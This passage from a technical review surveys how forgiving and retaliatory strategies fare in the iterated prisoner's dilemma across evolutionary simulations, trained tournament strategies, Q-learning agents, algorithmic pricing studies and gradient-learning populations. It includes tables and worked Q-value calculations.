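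Earlier simulations used small populations because every player had to meet every other. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, had each player choose a single random partner per generation, which made populations of up to 100,000 feasible. After the games, a player either adopted a random new strategy or compared its payoff with a random role model's, and was more likely to copy the role model if it had earned more. The new strategies often had probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1, because the most important known strategies do too.

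In populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, players with a memory of one or two rounds reached the highest possible payoff across the prisoner's dilemmas Nowak tried. Even when the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit, populations of this size under strong selection cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. At mutation rates below 0.01%, these populations defected more often than they cooperated.

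Populations of 100 did much worse. Nowak attributes the loss of cooperation to drift, which makes reciprocators so lenient that defectors can exploit them. More mutation can lengthen the periods of cooperation in a large population, because it maintains a diverse mix of strategies that slows this drift, but it shortens them in a population of 100.

Players in Nowak's simulations could cooperate almost all the time even if they forgave very slowly. If cooperating means giving up 0.95 points for each point the other player gains, a reactive player can forgive at most 5% of defections before defecting against it becomes profitable. Two such players would need 20 rounds on average to stop retaliating after a mistake. But the lowest possible error rate in the simulations is one in 10,000. If both players erred that rarely, they would make a mistake only about once in 5,000 rounds and would still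 spend over 99% of the game cooperating.

The range of available strategies also affected payoffs. When Nowak restricted players to the 16 memory-one strategies that make no random choices, even populations of 1,000 fell short of the highest payoff in most games. With the 65,536 two-round strategies that make no random choices, populations of that size reached it in every game. When random choices were allowed, the two-round strategies that evolved in games where steady cooperation gives the highest payoff could correct mistakes.

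### Forgiver and Grim in the alternating game

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) let probabilistic strategies mutate and compete, and to their surprise win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) did better than tit-for-tat. Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates again, does poorly when both players move at the same time. In Baek and colleagues' results for the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, WSLS was the most common at 26% and Forgiver had about 5% when cooperating cost 20% of the benefit. At a cost of 60%, always defect led with 27%, followed by a version of Grim with 22%, while Forgiver fell to 2.5%.

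Forgiver did far better when Zagorsky and colleagues had players take turns, the setting where it can repair a mistake and WSLS cannot. They started from many random mixtures of 26 strategies and followed each mixture until the strategies' shares stopped changing. Matches lasted 100 rounds on average, and 5% of moves went wrong. The table shows the final population for different benefits of cooperation, with its cost fixed at 1.

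| Benefit | ALLD | Grim | Mixture led by Forgiver | Mixture led by a Forgiver that opens with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% | under 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% | 3% |

At a benefit of 3, Forgiver makes up 83% of the mixture in which it is the most common strategy. Most of the rest are strategies that end up cooperating unconditionally, with some TFT and a trace of WSLS. Two Forgivers earn about 175 points each in a match, while a constant defector earns only 148 against Forgiver, so defectors cannot invade. TFT and ALLC both earn slightly more than 175 against Forgiver, so they can spread at first. But TFT players then lose points by repeatedly retaliating against each other, and WSLS exploits ALLC, so both stay rare.

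The two unforgiving outcomes, ALLD and Grim, are just as hard for Forgiver to invade. Forgiver loses 36 points in a match with ALLD and 13 in a match with Grim. Zagorsky and colleagues' payoffs imply that, in a population of only Forgiver and Grim, Forgiver would do better only if it made up more than about 64% of the players. The threshold against ALLD alone is almost the same, whereas TFT would need only 5% or 6% in either case. Forgiver thus has the same difficulty as GTFT in spreading from small numbers. It presumably overcomes this in the random mixtures because they contain other reciprocators.

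When Zagorsky and colleagues added mutation, populations of ALLD shifted to Grim, but Grim and the Forgiver mixture both remained stable. Whether a population became forgiving therefore depended on its starting composition. A higher error rate made the forgiving outcome much less likely, but it raised the share of unconditional cooperators in the populations that did become forgiving.

### When forgiveness has a price

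The players in these models can respond to a defection only by cooperating or defecting. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) adds agreements and apologies. Before the first round, a player can propose that both cooperate throughout, and the other can accept or refuse. A player who then defects, deliberately or by mistake, can apologize by paying the other player, which keeps the agreement in force. If the defector doesn't apologize, it pays a fixed compensation and the agreement ends.

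| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Players | 100 |
| Benefit and cost of cooperating | 2 and 1 |
| Chance of another round | 0.9, or 10 rounds on average |
| Cost of proposing an agreement | 0.25, shared if both propose |
| Compensation for breaking it | 4 |
| Error rate | 1% or 10% of moves |

Without apologies, the most successful players proposed an agreement, kept it, and defected for the rest of the game once either side had broken it. Even with this harsh rule, players cooperated more than in a population that could make no agreements. Apologies raised cooperation further, but only when the cost of apologizing fell within a certain range. The upper end of the range below applies to a 10% error rate in games that continue after an agreement fails.

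| Cost of an apology | Most successful players |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Those who make agreements, defect, and apologise every time |
| Between 1 and 4 | Those who cooperate and apologise for mistakes, at their most common |
| From 4 to about 7 | The same players, though less common |
| Above about 7 | Those who never apologise and take revenge |

The apology's cost has a lower limit because a player who defects saves the cost of cooperating, which is 1. If an apology costs less than that, the player gains by defecting and apologising in every round. The exact limit depends on who proposed the agreement. A cheat who leaves the other player to pay for the proposal gains slightly more, so without errors an apology has to cost about 1.19 for honest proposers to have an advantage over such cheats.

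An apology that costs more than 4 is more expensive than simply breaking the agreement. When two players who both apologise meet, their payments to each other tend to cancel out over time. But a player who apologises to a partner that never does pays more for its own mistake than it would receive for one of the partner's. This probably explains why expensive apologies survive for a while and then disappear.

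Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues built in the rule that an apology is always forgiven, so forgiveness is less free to evolve here than in the earlier models. Only players' use of the arrangement evolves. In a second version, players could each set the size of the apology they offered and the smallest they would accept. Those who demanded more than they offered always did badly, and costly apologies again disappeared when their cost was too high. Free apologies, which amount to forgiving without any apology, helped only when cooperation brought a large benefit relative to its cost. The successful players in the main model forgave a defection if it was followed by a costly apology, but they did not return to cooperation after an agreement was broken.

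### Strategies trained against a fixed field

In an evolving population, a successful strategy changes the opponents it will face. Researchers can instead keep the opponents fixed and search for the strategy that scores best against them. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 others from a public software library. Some of the trained strategies were lookup tables that list a response to each recent history of play, and others were small neural networks or machines with a few internal states. For most of them, an evolutionary algorithm ranked 40 candidates by average payoff alone, kept the top 10, and made variants of them for the next generation, for up to 500 generations.

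The trained strategies then entered a tournament of 176 strategies with Axelrod's payoffs and 200 rounds per match. They took the first 11 places by median score over 50,000 repetitions. The leaders never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and exploited weaker opponents. Harper and colleagues also ran the tournament with a 5% chance that each move would flip. The table gives average points per round for some strategies that finished in the top 15 of both versions.

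| Strategy | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16-state machine trained without noise | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| 16-state machine trained with noise | 2.92 | 2.52 |
| Neural network trained without noise | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| Neural network trained with noise | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| Desired Belief Strategy (DBS), designed by people for noisy games | 2.86 | 2.57 |

Training with noise lowered the 16-state machine's score by about 0.03 points a round in the noiseless tournament and raised it by 0.14 in the noisy one. Yet unforgiving rules also did well in the noisy tournament. Spiteful Tit For Tat, which copies the opponent's last move until the opponent defects twice in a row and then defects forever, came ninth.

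The simplest strategies that Harper and colleagues trained used only the last round as memory. Without random choices, training produced a strategy that cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise, which they identify with Grim. With random choices allowed, training produced the memory-one strategy (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). This strategy is lenient about half the time after being exploited, but it shows no contrition, since it always defects again after exploiting a cooperator. It also seldom cooperates after mutual defection.

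These probabilities make the strategy very bad at recovering from a mistake when it plays a copy of itself. The player that slipped keeps defecting, and in each round its partner has about a 50% chance of starting to defect as well. To escape mutual defection, both must cooperate in the same round, which happens about once in 70 attempts. The pair needs about 100 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, which is half the match. The strategy still averaged 2.90 points a round in the tournament without noise, more than the human-designed strategies, because there were no accidental defections and copies of it kept cooperating with each other.

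Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, looked for traits that winners share. They ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. In one example tournament, the top five strategies cooperated between 28% and 57% of the time directly after being exploited, and three of the five never cooperated after exploiting an opponent. Across all noise-free tournaments with a fixed length, winners always cooperated after mutual cooperation and almost always defected after mutual defection. Strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to rank somewhat lower, but this correlation is weak and includes strategies that forgive everything, so we cannot infer from it how much leniency would be best.

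The results of their noisy tournaments are harder to interpret, because the chance of a flipped move ranged from 0 to 100%. Above 50%, a strategy mostly does the opposite of what its designer intended. In the tournaments below 50%, Spiteful Tit For Tat ranked second, Grim ranked fourth, and even ALLD made the top 15. A strategy called Forgiver ranked sixth, but it is probably not the one Zagorsky and colleagues studied. DBS, which won Harper and colleagues' tournament at 5% noise, was not in the top 15.

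Differences in noise probably explain much of this disagreement. About half of the tournaments with noise below 50% had noise above 25%, meaning that more than one move in four was the reverse of what the player intended. At that level, a reciprocator's responses to cooperation and defection differ by at most half as much as they would without noise, so it can safely forgive less. Many matches were also short. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), the later version of the analysis, concludes that no strategy yet performs well across such diverse conditions.

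Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's original entries with the same software library to make a field of 272 strategies, which they tested at 0%, 1% and 5% noise. They gave more conditional advice, recommending generosity when there is noise and quick retaliation when matches are short. Trained strategies still ranked highest, partly because they could exploit weaker ones, and the best of Axelrod's entries came 16th.

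The best strategy also depends on the mix of opponents and the goal of training. Harper and colleagues suggest that their trained strategies may have become cooperative partly because several opponents retaliate harshly. They did not find the same behaviour when they trained strategies to take over a population in a Moran process instead of maximising average payoff. These strategies use their opening moves as a signal to recognise copies of themselves.

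Match length can also make an unforgiving strategy look forgiving. In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Li, Nath and Al-amin (2026) compare ten hand-picked strategies. The subtitle mentions deep reinforcement learning and genetic search, but they leave deep networks and a genetic search to future work. In a population of 100 with 2% noise and matches of 20 rounds, about 81% of moves were cooperative. The two most common strategies were tit-for-two-tats, with 28% of the population, and a version of Grim that defects permanently after seeing two defections, with 26%.

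Tit-for-two-tats and this version of Grim are both lenient towards a first defection, but only tit-for-two-tats returns to cooperation after retaliating. Matches of 20 rounds rarely reveal this difference. With 2% noise, a partner that always tries to cooperate will defect twice or more in only about 6% of such matches, so this version of Grim would rarely stop cooperating with it. In matches of 200 rounds, the same partner would trigger permanent retaliation about 91% of the time.

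## Q-learning agents

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways for an agent to adjust its strategy as it plays, based on the rewards it receives. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and updates one estimate after every round.

### How the agent learns

An agent that remembers only the last round can be in four situations (CC, CD, DC and DD) and has two actions in each. Everything it has learned is in a table of eight estimates, called Q-values. Q(DD, C), for example, is the estimated value of cooperating after both players defected. After each round, the agent updates the entry for the situation it was in and the action it took:

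new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the new situation − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. It plays the same role as the probability w of another round. With a small probability ε, the agent explores by choosing an action at random. Without exploration, it might never find out that an action with a low estimate is actually good.

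Suppose two agents have been defecting against each other for a long time, with Axelrod's payoffs, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so Q(DD, D) is 10. Cooperating once against a defector earns nothing and delays those 10 points by a round, so Q(DD, C) is 9. Now both agents happen to explore in the same round, and both cooperate. Each gets 3 points and moves to situation CC. If an agent's best estimate for CC is 25, perhaps from an earlier spell of cooperation, its new Q(DD, C) is

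9 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 25 − 9) = 10.65.

The agent now values cooperation after mutual defection more than defection, so it will cooperate the next time. If its best estimate for CC had been only 10, Q(DD, C) would have risen to 9.3 and the agent would have kept defecting. If the other agent had defected as usual, Q(DD, C) would have stayed at 9. To escape mutual defection in this way, the agents must explore at the same time and already expect cooperation to be valuable.

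### The strategies two learners can settle on

Two learners stop changing once each one's strategy is the best reply to the other's. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) checked which of the 16 memory-one strategies that make no random choices are the best reply to a copy of themselves after all four possible outcomes of the previous round, including those that arise only after a mistake. Only always defect (ALLD), Grim and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) passed. Grim here is the one-round version, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round.

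| Strategy | Condition on the discount factor | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 6, 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | None | Always | Always |
| Grim | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | Above 0.5 | Above 0.4 |
| WSLS | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Never | Above 0.67 |

Tit-for-tat (TFT) fails for the same reason that it is not evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes: after a copy of itself exploits it, cooperating yields more than retaliating. With Axelrod's payoffs and γ = 0.9, retaliating keeps the two players taking turns exploiting each other, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3, while cooperating from then on is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

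A less patient agent would not learn TFT either. A TFT opponent cooperates next after both CC and CD, so the agent faces the same choice in both situations and prefers the same action. If γ is below two thirds, it prefers to retaliate after CD, as TFT would, but it also prefers to defect after CC, where TFT would cooperate.

The condition for WSLS comes from comparing two rounds. A player that defects once against a WSLS copy gets T and then P before cooperation resumes, while steady cooperation would have given it R twice. Defecting is worse if T + γP < R + γR, which gives the condition in the table. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor would have to exceed (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which is impossible. With these payoffs, two identical learners can therefore settle on only ALLD or Grim from the list, and neither strategy restores cooperation after a mistake.

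Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, shows that learners that remember two rounds can also sustain a strategy called All-or-None. It cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in both of the last two rounds, so after a mistake both players defect twice before they cooperate again. With Axelrod's payoffs, this longer punishment deters defection once γ exceeds about 0.62, but the pair loses 9 points per mistake, compared with 5 under WSLS. Ueda's result covers whether two learners would keep this strategy once they had it, not whether they would find it among all the strategies with a two-round memory.

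Even when WSLS is the best reply, its advantage over defecting can be small. With payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, Usui and Ueda calculate that cooperating with a WSLS player after mutual cooperation is worth 40 and defecting is worth 39.3. Their simulated Q-learner still learned WSLS against an opponent that already played it.

With γ = 0.2, the best reply to Grim is ALLD, but a Q-learner playing against an error-free Grim player learned Grim instead. The learner's first defection ended cooperation permanently, so it had only one chance to learn the value of defecting against a cooperator. When Usui and Ueda gave the Grim player a 1% error rate, cooperation sometimes restarted, and the Q-learner learned ALLD as predicted.

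### From mutual defection to win-stay, lose-shift

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from always defecting (ALLD) to win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). The two copies share one table of Q-values. In the simplest version, they never explore, and they begin by defecting in every situation. The numbers below come from applying the paper's conditions to payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 with γ = 0.9.

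1. Both agents keep defecting, so only Q(DD, D) changes. It falls towards 10, the value of permanent mutual defection. If Q(DD, C) started above 10, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and the agents begin to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They now play a strategy called lose-shift, which cooperates only after DD, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Q(CC, D) falls towards 24.2, the value of this alternation. If Q(CC, C) started above 24.2, the agents eventually begin to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well.
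3. They now play WSLS and cooperate in every round. Q(CC, C) rises towards 40, and their strategy no longer changes.

This path depends on optimistic starting values. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperating after DD is worth only 9, but the agent has to start with an estimate above 10. The estimate stays too high because the agent does not try cooperating after DD while defection still looks better. Q(DD, C) must also start below 24.2, and Q(CC, C) below 40. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, the agents did not reach WSLS if any of the conditions failed.

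Because the copies share a table and never explore, they always make the same move. CD and DC therefore never occur, and their entries never change. The agents learn to cooperate after mutual defection, but their readiness to retaliate is left over from the ALLD strategy they started with.

Exploration lets the agents experience exploitation. The other player cannot tell an exploratory defection from an implementation error, so exploration acts as noise. Bertrand and colleagues proved that with low enough exploration and learning rates, the agents very probably still reach WSLS or lose-shift. They count both as cooperative, although two lose-shift players cooperate only in every other round. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, lower rates made cooperation more likely, and agents that explored 20% of the time never learned to cooperate. At that rate, WSLS is no longer the best reply to itself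 because too many random moves interrupt the cooperation that makes it worthwhile.

They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a small neural network replaces the table. Nobody can set a network's starting estimates directly, so they first trained it against a random player for 500 iterations, which taught it to always defect. It then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. The network first became lenient, cooperating after being exploited. It then began to cooperate after mutual defection, and later after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000 it lost this leniency and began to retaliate against exploitation again, which left it with WSLS.

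### Two separate learners

Agents with separate tables can learn different things from the same round, and Bertrand and colleagues' proof does not cover them. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two such agents using Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next situation by the agent's best action there, while Expected SARSA averages over all the actions the agent might take, including exploratory ones, according to their probability. In one of their games, the payoffs were 1.5 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for cooperating alone.

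By their formulas, WSLS is harder to sustain the more the agents explore. For these payoffs, the discount factor has to exceed 0.5 if the agents hardly explore, 0.60 if they choose at random in 10% of rounds, and 0.93 if they do so in 30%. Above about 33%, no discount factor is high enough.

Exploration also makes Grim a poor basis for cooperation. If two Grim players each choose at random in 1% of rounds, half of those choices are defections, so one of them ends cooperation about once in 100 rounds. Cooperation resumes only when both cooperate by chance in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds.

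Barfuss and Meylahn then isolated the effect of chance on learning. An idealized learner updates its estimates with exact averages, as if it had seen infinitely many rounds between updates. Starting from random Q-values, pairs of idealized learners reached WSLS at most 40–50% of the time, and only if their learning and exploration rates were low. Real learners see a limited sample of rounds, so their estimates fluctuate. When the agents updated after batches of a few thousand rounds, the share that played WSLS rose to over 80%, and to close to 100% in some settings.

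More accurate information thus led to less cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this is because WSLS is more stable than the other two end points under random fluctuations, though they don't have a formal theory of these fluctuations. In their simulations, the shares of pairs playing ALLD and Grim first rose and then fell, while the share playing WSLS kept growing. Learning was also slow. It took about 100,000 rounds with batches and about a million when the agents updated after every round, and few real relationships involve that many interactions.

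### Why Q-learners rarely become generous

None of these learners ended up with generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), although GTFT does well in evolutionary simulations. A Q-learner takes the action with the higher estimated value, so in each situation it settles on either cooperation or defection, whereas GTFT cooperates after some defections and not others. Exploration adds some randomness, but at the same rate in every situation. An agent that explored enough to cooperate after a third of defections would also defect a third of the time after the other player cooperated.

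Even an agent that could learn probabilities would have little reason to stay at GTFT, because it would choose at random only if both actions had exactly the same value. Against a reactive opponent in the donation game, the values are equal only when the opponent's generosity is exactly at its limit. Below the limit, the agent learns to cooperate unconditionally, and a second learner can exploit that. Usui and Ueda left strategies with random choices for later work.

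Designers can give agents some leniency instead of leaving them to learn it. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) studied agents that do not remember the last round and keep only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. These agents easily get stuck in mutual defection. With a learning rate of 0.1, none of the simulated pairs escaped within 10,000 rounds. With a learning rate of 0.5 and 10% exploration, 92% escaped at some point, but on average the pairs cooperated in only 16% of rounds.

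Compte then added a small bonus to the estimate for cooperation when the agent chose its action, so that it kept cooperating until its estimate for defection was clearly higher. Mutual defection was worth 1 point a round and mutual cooperation 2. When only one agent had a bonus of 0.02, mutual cooperation rose to 39% of rounds, and that agent's average payoff rose from 1.16 to 1.38. A firm that tried several versions of its software could discover that the biased one earns more. The agent does not learn the bias, however, and Compte notes that players may be unable to learn that more leniency would raise their payoffs.

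### Price wars that end

The best-known evidence that Q-learners return to cooperation comes from economics, where researchers worry about it because competing firms cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms whose Q-learning agents chose among 15 prices in each period. The agents remembered both firms' last prices, which gives 225 possible situations instead of the four in a game with two actions. They explored less over time and learned to charge well above the competitive price.

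In each of 1,000 simulated markets, the researchers waited until the agents had finished learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and the two then gradually raised their prices to the old level. In most cases the punishment ended after 5–7 periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut lowered the discounted profits of the agent that made it.

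Both sides took part in the punishment, as in a pair of WSLS players. When the usual price was 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, and the agent that had been forced to cut its price set its next one only slightly higher on average. Calvano and colleagues never observed Grim. They explain that an exploratory price cut would have trapped two Grim players in a long price war, so strategies that can restart cooperation have an advantage while the agents are still exploring.

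Two simpler pricing experiments produced rules that are easier to interpret. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners learned win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the Q-learner converged to a rule that punishes a deviation for one period and rewards mutual cooperation.

### Punishment or an artefact of learning

Economists agree that prices recover after a forced cut, but they disagree about whether the low prices before they do are a learned punishment. Calvano and colleagues point out that when the forced cut was small, both agents cut their prices even further in the next period, which a mere drift back to the resting point would not obviously explain. Agents that heavily discounted future profits or had no memory also priced much more competitively, as one would expect if the threat of punishment kept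 prices high.

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price increases set off price wars too. A rival's higher price doesn't harm a firm, so punishing it is odd. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicated both findings and ran further tests on 1,024 pairs of trained agents that had stopped learning. The price index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

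| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price once | Prices recover in 98% of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average |
| Force one agent to raise its price once | The rival cuts its price in 94% of pairs, and prices then recover |
| Replace the learned Q-values with random ones | Prices still recover in 70% of trials, but take almost three times as long |
| Play against an opponent that punishes for ever | 77% of agents undercut it within four periods |
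| Pair agents from different training runs | The price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the most profitable way to deviate | It raises an agent's profit by 17.5% on average |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rely mainly on the finding that in 89% of trained pairs, every combination of prices eventually leads back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the pair recovers from any disturbance. But two win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players also return to mutual cooperation from all four possible outcomes of a round, and WSLS makes defection unprofitable when the players are patient enough. Recovery from every starting point therefore doesn't rule out real punishment.

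The last two tests are harder to reconcile with it. WSLS players from different training runs would cooperate as soon as they met, whereas the pricing agents' high prices mostly disappeared when they changed partners. An effective punishment would also make every deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. A longer plan that anticipates the rival's reactions is usually profitable, but the agents never found it because they had stopped exploring. When the researchers retrained five pairs with the original study's stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

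In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to an earlier critique, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that agents which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Frick's more recent *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) partly supports them, using a different learning method. Some pairs of its deep-learning agents, which could set any price, learned to collude within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the agents learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the profitable deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found can last longer than one period.

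If the critics are right, these agents have learned how to return to high prices with one particular partner, not a forgiving strategy that they could use with anyone else. Calvano and colleagues also paired agents from different markets and let them continue learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the new partners began to coordinate again, but only after tens of thousands more periods.

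## Gradient learners and agents that anticipate each other's learning

A Q-learner ends up either always cooperating or always defecting in each situation, so it cannot learn to forgive a third of defections. An agent that learns by gradient ascent can, because it adjusts the probabilities in its strategy directly. It calculates which small change would raise its own payoff fastest, assuming everyone else's strategy stays fixed, and takes a step in that direction.

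### Which way an agent moves

For a reactive strategy (p, q), the gradient consists of two numbers, the rate at which the payoff rises with p and the rate at which it rises with q. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive both for the donation game, with benefit b and cost c. Let r₁ be the learner's p − q, r₂ the opponent's p − q, and x₂ the share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates over a long game. Their formulas then simplify to

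gradient in p = (br₂ − c) × x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

gradient in q = (br₂ − c) × (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

The denominator is always positive, so both numbers have the same sign, which depends only on whether the opponent's p − q exceeds the threshold c/b. If it does, the learner becomes more cooperative after both cooperation and defection, and if it falls below the threshold, the learner becomes less cooperative after both. The two numbers differ in size because the learner's p matters only in rounds after the opponent cooperated, and its q only in rounds after the opponent defected.

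The table shows this calculation for a learner with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3 when b = 1 and c = 1/2. The learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to give the size of the step, is 0.2.

| | Opponent (0.9, 0.1) | Opponent (0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's p − q | 0.8, above c/b | 0.2, below c/b |
| Share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates | 57% | 40% |
| Gradient in p | +0.28 | −0.13 |
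| Gradient in q | +0.22 | −0.20 |
| Learner's strategy after one step | (0.86, 0.34) | (0.77, 0.26) |

The learner becomes more forgiving against the stricter opponent, which forgives only 10% of defections. The other opponent forgives 30% but rewards cooperation so weakly that the learner does better by forgiving less.

### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin applied this rule to 2,500 agents with c/b = 1/2. Each agent started with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. In every learning step, each agent calculated its average gradient against the whole population, and all agents updated their values simultaneously. The limits of 0.001 and 0.999 act like a small rate of implementation error, because no agent can respond with complete certainty.

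In one population, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39. The population with a uniform rate ended at always defect (ALLD), while the one with varied rates ended close to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), with p near 1 and q near the theoretical limit of one half. Two such players take only about two rounds on average to resume cooperation after a mistake. The agents' only reward was their payoff in the game, so this forgiveness is emergent in the report's sense.

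Both populations first lost almost all their forgiveness. In a random population, only about one opponent in eight has p − q above one half, so every agent initially gains by cooperating less. At this stage, agents quickly lose both their readiness to return cooperation (p) and their readiness to forgive (q), with p falling at between half and twice the rate of q.

The slowest learners have barely changed their strategies by the time most of the others defect. The gradient then changes direction, because p rarely matters when opponents almost never cooperate. Against a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that reaches this stage with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 would therefore lose almost all its forgiveness while its p fell by only about 0.001, which would make it a tit-for-tat (TFT) player.

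Eventually all the agents have q at its minimum and differ only in p. Wolfe and Plotkin found that the population with a uniform rate had the higher average p at this point, but the population with varied rates had the higher maximum. The maximum matters more because near-TFT players gain much from each other. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, when two agents with p = 0.95 meet, the encounter pushes each agent's p up as strongly as about 180 constant defectors push it down. For two agents with p = 0.7, the figure is less than three.

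Switching the learning rates at this stage tested whether the spread of p decides the outcome. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached GTFT after all its agents switched to the same, sufficiently low rate, and the other population still ended at ALLD after its agents switched to varied rates. Slow learners therefore matter because they preserve reciprocity during the collapse.

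In the cooperative population, p then rises. Once p − q exceeds one half for most agents, cooperating after a defection also increases an agent's payoff, so q rises along with p. By step 5,800, all the agents had p at its maximum, and their average q was 0.41. As average q approached one half, a few very forgiving agents lowered their p because they could defect with little penalty. The rest responded by forgiving less, which made exploitation less rewarding, and all but one of the deviating agents returned to cooperating. That agent was still exploiting the others when the simulation ended at step 25,000.

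### What Wolfe and Plotkin proved

Several steps in this account rest only on simulation.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Every population loses nearly all its forgiveness | Simulation |
| Slow learners keep a high p during the collapse | Simulation, supported by an exact calculation for a population of defectors |
| With q at its minimum and p low enough across the population, all agents reach ALLD | Proof |
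| With q at its minimum and p high enough, all agents reach TFT | Proof, but only if q is held at its minimum |
| The population moves from there to GTFT | Simulation |
| With p at its maximum, GTFT is the only point at which no agent gains by changing q | Proof |
| If agents with a uniform, not too high learning rate all shift from GTFT to one strategy with a lower p − q, they never return | Proof |
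| Populations with varied rates return to GTFT after a disturbance | Simulation |

The two conditions on p do not determine the outcome for many populations, including both simulated ones when their agents first reached the minimum q. The population with a uniform rate met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900. The other began to forgive before it met the condition for TFT.

GTFT is also a fragile equilibrium, since shifting even one agent can make the whole population start changing strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by moving a random share of 250 agents slightly away from GTFT. Populations with varied rates recovered in all 500 trials, while those with a uniform rate never recovered.

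Cooperation became more common as the benefit of cooperating grew relative to its cost and as learning rates varied more, but for some ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation was enough. Outcomes were mixed among 10 agents but almost fully predictable among 1,000. With random noise in the updates, a population with a uniform learning rate also ended near GTFT. Noise did not help agents that learned in isolated pairs. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation. These results apply to reactive strategies and to agents that begin with a wide range of them. The starting range matters because slow learners cannot preserve a high p if no agent starts with one.

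### Learning from many partners

Learners in an earlier model came to cooperate even though they all learned at the same rate. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) studied 1,000 gradient learners with memory-one strategies and Axelrod's payoffs. When each player kept the same partner, most pairs ended in mutual defection and the average payoff stayed close to 1. When players met a new random partner before every step, the average fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

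When McAvoy and colleagues limited players to reactive strategies, most first moved towards ALLD, while a minority stayed near TFT. Once defectors were common, this minority gained by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving, which gave the defectors a reason to cooperate. The final population forgave some defections, but not enough for anyone to gain by exploiting it. Nowak and Sigmund found a similar path in 1992, although McAvoy and colleagues' players improved their own strategies and never copied anyone.

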